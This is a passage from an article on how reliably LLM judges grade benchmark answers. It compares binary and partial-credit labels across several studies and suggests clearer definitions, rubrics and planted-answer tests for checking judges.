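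Grading errors matter less when they cancel out, but Claude's mostly didn't. With half credit, the average score is 62.3% using the person's labels and 51.8% using Claude's. Under the other two schemes, Claude's labels also give an average 10 or 11 points lower than the person's. Mankour and colleagues accept this strictness because they consider it worse for a benchmark to inflate scores. The strictness wouldn't change rankings if it affected every system equally, but a system whose correct answers use unusual wording could lose more points than the others.

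### Why judges struggle with the middle

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had judges grade separately under each scheme. Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, judged how well passages answered search queries from two TREC collections. One test allowed only the answers "relevant" and "non-relevant", while the other used the four-grade scale of TREC's human assessors, from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

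Kappa was lower with four grades for every model on both collections. For Qwen 3 8B on the 2019 queries, it fell from 0.42 to 0.22. The models often gave non-relevant passages a middle grade but rarely the top one. Much of the disagreement was therefore small, and ordinary kappa counts small disagreements as heavily as large ones.

Yu and colleagues also merged the four grades into two, splitting them between 1 and 2 as TREC usually does. With the merged grades, the models overrated fewer passages than when they had only two labels to choose from. So a judge may be stricter when it has a label for doubtful answers, even if that label later counts as a fail.

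Another possible explanation is that a judge that sees only the words "relevant" and "non-relevant" may not know that TREC counts grade 1, which it calls "related," as non-relevant. If so, explaining this in the instructions might work as well as adding grades. The models were also much weaker than the judges in most current benchmarks, so the effect may be larger or smaller for those judges.

The models' confidence did not help identify their mistakes. In the four-grade test on the 2019 queries, Qwen's average confidence was 97.7% when it correctly labeled a passage relevant and 97.6% when it incorrectly did so. Having a person review only the low-confidence labels would have missed most of the errors.

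Partial credit is even harder to judge for mathematical proofs. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade AI-written solutions to olympiad problems from 0 to 7. On solutions from the MathArena website, its grades differed from human grades by 2.32 points on average. Giving every solution the average human grade would have reduced the difference to 1.87 points.

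Gemini was good at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it gave incomplete ones too much credit and almost never graded a solution below 3. A pass/fail grade would therefore have looked quite reliable. Mahdavi and colleagues explain that a judge can fail a proof just by finding a gap, but to give partial credit it has to work out how much progress the attempt made, which is difficult if it can't complete the proof by that route.

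This supports binary grading more for proofs than for short factual answers. A judge can see that "seafood" is less specific than "grilled salmon" without solving a problem, but it still needs a rule for how much detail is enough.

The number of points on a scale doesn't determine agreement by itself. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls when the ratings differ in either order or level. The students' average ratings and the models' average ratings agreed best on the 0–5 scale:

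| Scale | All items | Text similarity (STS-B) | Summaries (SummEval) | Chat replies (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The 0–10 scale came last overall, behind 0–100, so shorter scales are not always better. The best scale varied by task, and the task made a much bigger difference than the scale did. The experiment provides little evidence for choosing between two labels and three, because it tested neither. Raters could also use fractions, so even the 0–5 scale allowed far more than six ratings.

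### Errors that binary grading can hide

A judge that often agrees with human graders on binary labels may still accept bad answers. The test set may contain few answers of the kind the judge gets wrong, or the human graders may be making the same mistake.

Penfield Labs tested the judge that researchers commonly use for LoCoMo by giving it deliberately wrong answers. They wrote one for each of the 1,540 answerable questions and graded them with GPT-4o-mini, using the instructions from published evaluations. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that were on the right topic but missed every detail. A memory system produces this kind of answer when it finds the right conversation but fails to extract the fact.

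The judge's 63% acceptance rate for vague answers isn't a margin of error, so Penfield Labs go too far in concluding that score differences of less than 63 points on LoCoMo can't be interpreted. If two systems give the same small number of vague answers, the judge inflates both scores by about the same small amount. The comparison becomes unreliable when one system is vague much more often, as in this invented example, which assumes that the judge accepts every correct answer, 63% of vague ones and 11% of specific errors.

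| System | Correct | Vague | Specific error | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 5% | 25% | 75.9% |
| D | 60% | 30% | 10% | 80.0% |

System D wins by 4 points although its share of correct answers is 10 percentage points lower. The binary labels can't reveal this because D's vague and correct answers have the same label.

A partial label would make the vague answers visible but wouldn't necessarily fix the scores. If a judge marked every vague answer partial, each would earn 0.5 points, not much less than the 0.63 they now average. System D would still get 75 points from its correct and vague answers, against 72.5 for system C. Correcting the scores requires either counting partial answers as wrong or setting a minimum level of detail that these answers don't meet.

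The audit also doesn't show that having two labels caused the problem. Penfield Labs didn't repeat the test with a third label, a stricter prompt or a stronger judge, and any of these might have lowered the acceptance rate.

The audit found 99 faulty reference answers among the 1,540. In 24 of them, the question attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. Another reference calls a car a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", with a picture caption describing a red sports car. The name comes from an annotator's image search term, which the tested systems never see. The best possible answer is therefore "a red sports car", which a lenient judge might accept but a strict one would reject. Leniency can hide faulty references as well as faulty answers.

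Penfield sells long-term memory for AI assistants, so it has a commercial interest in how people view the benchmarks its competitors use. But its list of errors and its scripts are public, so others can check its work. The similar rate of faulty references in *LazyMem* supports Penfield's findings about the references, but not the 62.81% figure.

Another group saw the same kind of leniency on a different benchmark. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, tested memory systems on LongMemEval and found that a simple binary judge could be "overly permissive". It could accept vague or poorly supported answers if they partly overlapped with the reference. They replaced it with a GPT-4.1-mini judge that has four labels:

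| Label | Used for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers that match the main fact in the reference | 1 |
| Partially correct | Relevant but incomplete answers | 0 |
| Incorrect | Wrong, contradictory or unrelated answers | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers too vague or evasive to check | 0 |

Because only the correct label earns a point, confusion among the other three labels doesn't affect the score. The judge's unreliable handling of partial answers changes the score only when it labels a partial answer correct or a correct answer partial.

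*Climate Finance Bench* shows the risk of this approach. When only Claude's "correct" labels count, 54 of the 174 answers that the person considered correct get no credit. Claude labeled 36 of those 54 incomplete. Lenient grading would have given those 36 full marks, but it would also have given full marks to 24 answers that both Claude and the person called incomplete.

Cai and colleagues' instructions also keep some of the old leniency. They tell the judge to be "reasonably generous" and to accept an answer that expresses "the same core fact/topic" as the reference. An answer can match the topic but miss the fact, as the vague answers in the LoCoMo audit did. The instructions list "insufficient" as a possible verdict but never define it, and under one rule the judge must mark an answer that lacks the core fact "incorrect" instead. Cai and colleagues don't give an acceptance rate for either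 the old or new judge when they explain the change, so it isn't clear how much the extra labels helped.

### What makes judges more reliable

The simplest improvement is to write label definitions that don't overlap. "Partial: the answer contains at least one required fact, leaves out at least one other, and states nothing false" gives a judge specific conditions to check, unlike "Partial: minor problems." The definitions also need to specify how to grade an answer that names only the topic and, for a binary judge, whether an incomplete answer passes.

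The tone of the instructions also affects how a judge scores. Overton found that an AI judge working without a reference answer gave generous scores to nearly everything when told simply to assess quality. When told to be strict and critical, the same model distinguished better between good and mediocre work. But a strict tone is less precise than a definition, because it may also make the judge reject correct answers in unfamiliar wording.

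Including examples in the criteria helps judges a little. Sharma and colleagues compared their criteria with versions without the short examples in brackets. The examples raised macro F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points with two labels and by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three. Perhaps the gains were larger with three labels because judges need more help with the boundaries of partial credit, but they are far smaller than the 18-point difference between the two schemes.

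Agreement between the judge and human annotators fell by 15 to 22 points when a language model expanded each criterion to about 100 words. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the longer versions changed the meaning or emphasis. The model had instructions to add missing information, so it may have added requirements that the annotators never considered. In that case the judge and the annotators were applying different criteria, and the low agreement doesn't show that the judge graded badly.

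For longer answers, designers can write a rubric for each problem. Mahdavi and colleagues' grading system writes one automatically. It groups known solutions by method and picks the group closest to the attempt. It then breaks a solution from that group into its main steps, divides the seven points among them, and grades the attempt against this rubric. The table shows the average error in points on both of their datasets.

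| Grading method | MathArena | IMO shortlist problems |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the judge | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| With a similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| With a reference solution and the best type of rubric | 1.26 | 1.19 |

On MathArena, the reference solution made almost no difference until the system turned it into a rubric listing what deserved credit. Running the simple judge several times and averaging its grades gave no consistent improvement, so the rubric's gain didn't come just from using more computation.

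Splitting an answer into separate facts can reduce the need for partial labels. A criterion that asks for "side effects and costs" invites a partial label whenever a report covers only one of them. If side effects and costs are separate criteria, each can have a yes-or-no label. The score still shows partial success, but no judge has to decide how much half an answer is worth. Designers may have to adjust the weights, since a topic split into five criteria would otherwise count five times.

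Splitting an answer into facts helps only if the facts are also scored separately. Suppose a judge labels each fact correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, and an answer contains all five required facts. If each fact earns a fifth of a point, the answer's average score will be 0.95. If the answer passes only when the judge finds all five facts, it will pass $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. Splitting can therefore make an all-or-nothing grade harsher even when the judge rarely makes a mistake.

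Every judge should also be tested on planted answers, as in the LoCoMo audit. The set should include several types of bad answer, such as vague answers, near misses, incomplete lists and correct answers with a false addition. It also needs correct answers in unusual wording, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would pass. Results for each type are more useful than an average, because an average depends on the mix of answers. The LoCoMo judge, for example, would look quite good on a set made up mostly of wrong names and dates.

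Even a small test like this can catch serious problems. If a judge's true acceptance rate for vague answers were 63%, an estimate from 100 of them would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it would be easy to distinguish from a rate of 10%. Researchers can also test judges by changing features that shouldn't affect the grade. When Yu and colleagues had another model shorten passages while keeping their meaning, the judges' relevance grades fell.

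When a judge and a person disagree, someone should check the answer before concluding that the judge is wrong. Stanford AI Lab divides flawed benchmark questions into ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers and grading problems, such as rejecting "$4.00" because the reference is "4". A better judge can fix only the grading problems.

It is tempting to use the error rates from such a test to correct published scores. If a judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of the rest, and gives a system a score of $m$, the corrected share of correct answers is

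$$c = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

For Claude's strict labels in *Climate Finance Bench*, $t = 120/174 = 0.69$ and $f = 18/156 = 0.12$. The best system in that benchmark scored 62%, which the formula corrects to 88%. But Claude labeled about 28% of that system's answers incorrect. If 88% of them had been correct, Claude's known error rates would have led it to label at most about 20% incorrect, so those rates must have been different for this system's answers.

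A judge's error rates depend on the mix of answers it grades. On LoCoMo, for example, they differ between vague answers and answers with specific errors. A correction worked out for one system can therefore mislead when applied to another, so researchers who want to correct scores need people to check a sample of answers from each system they compare.
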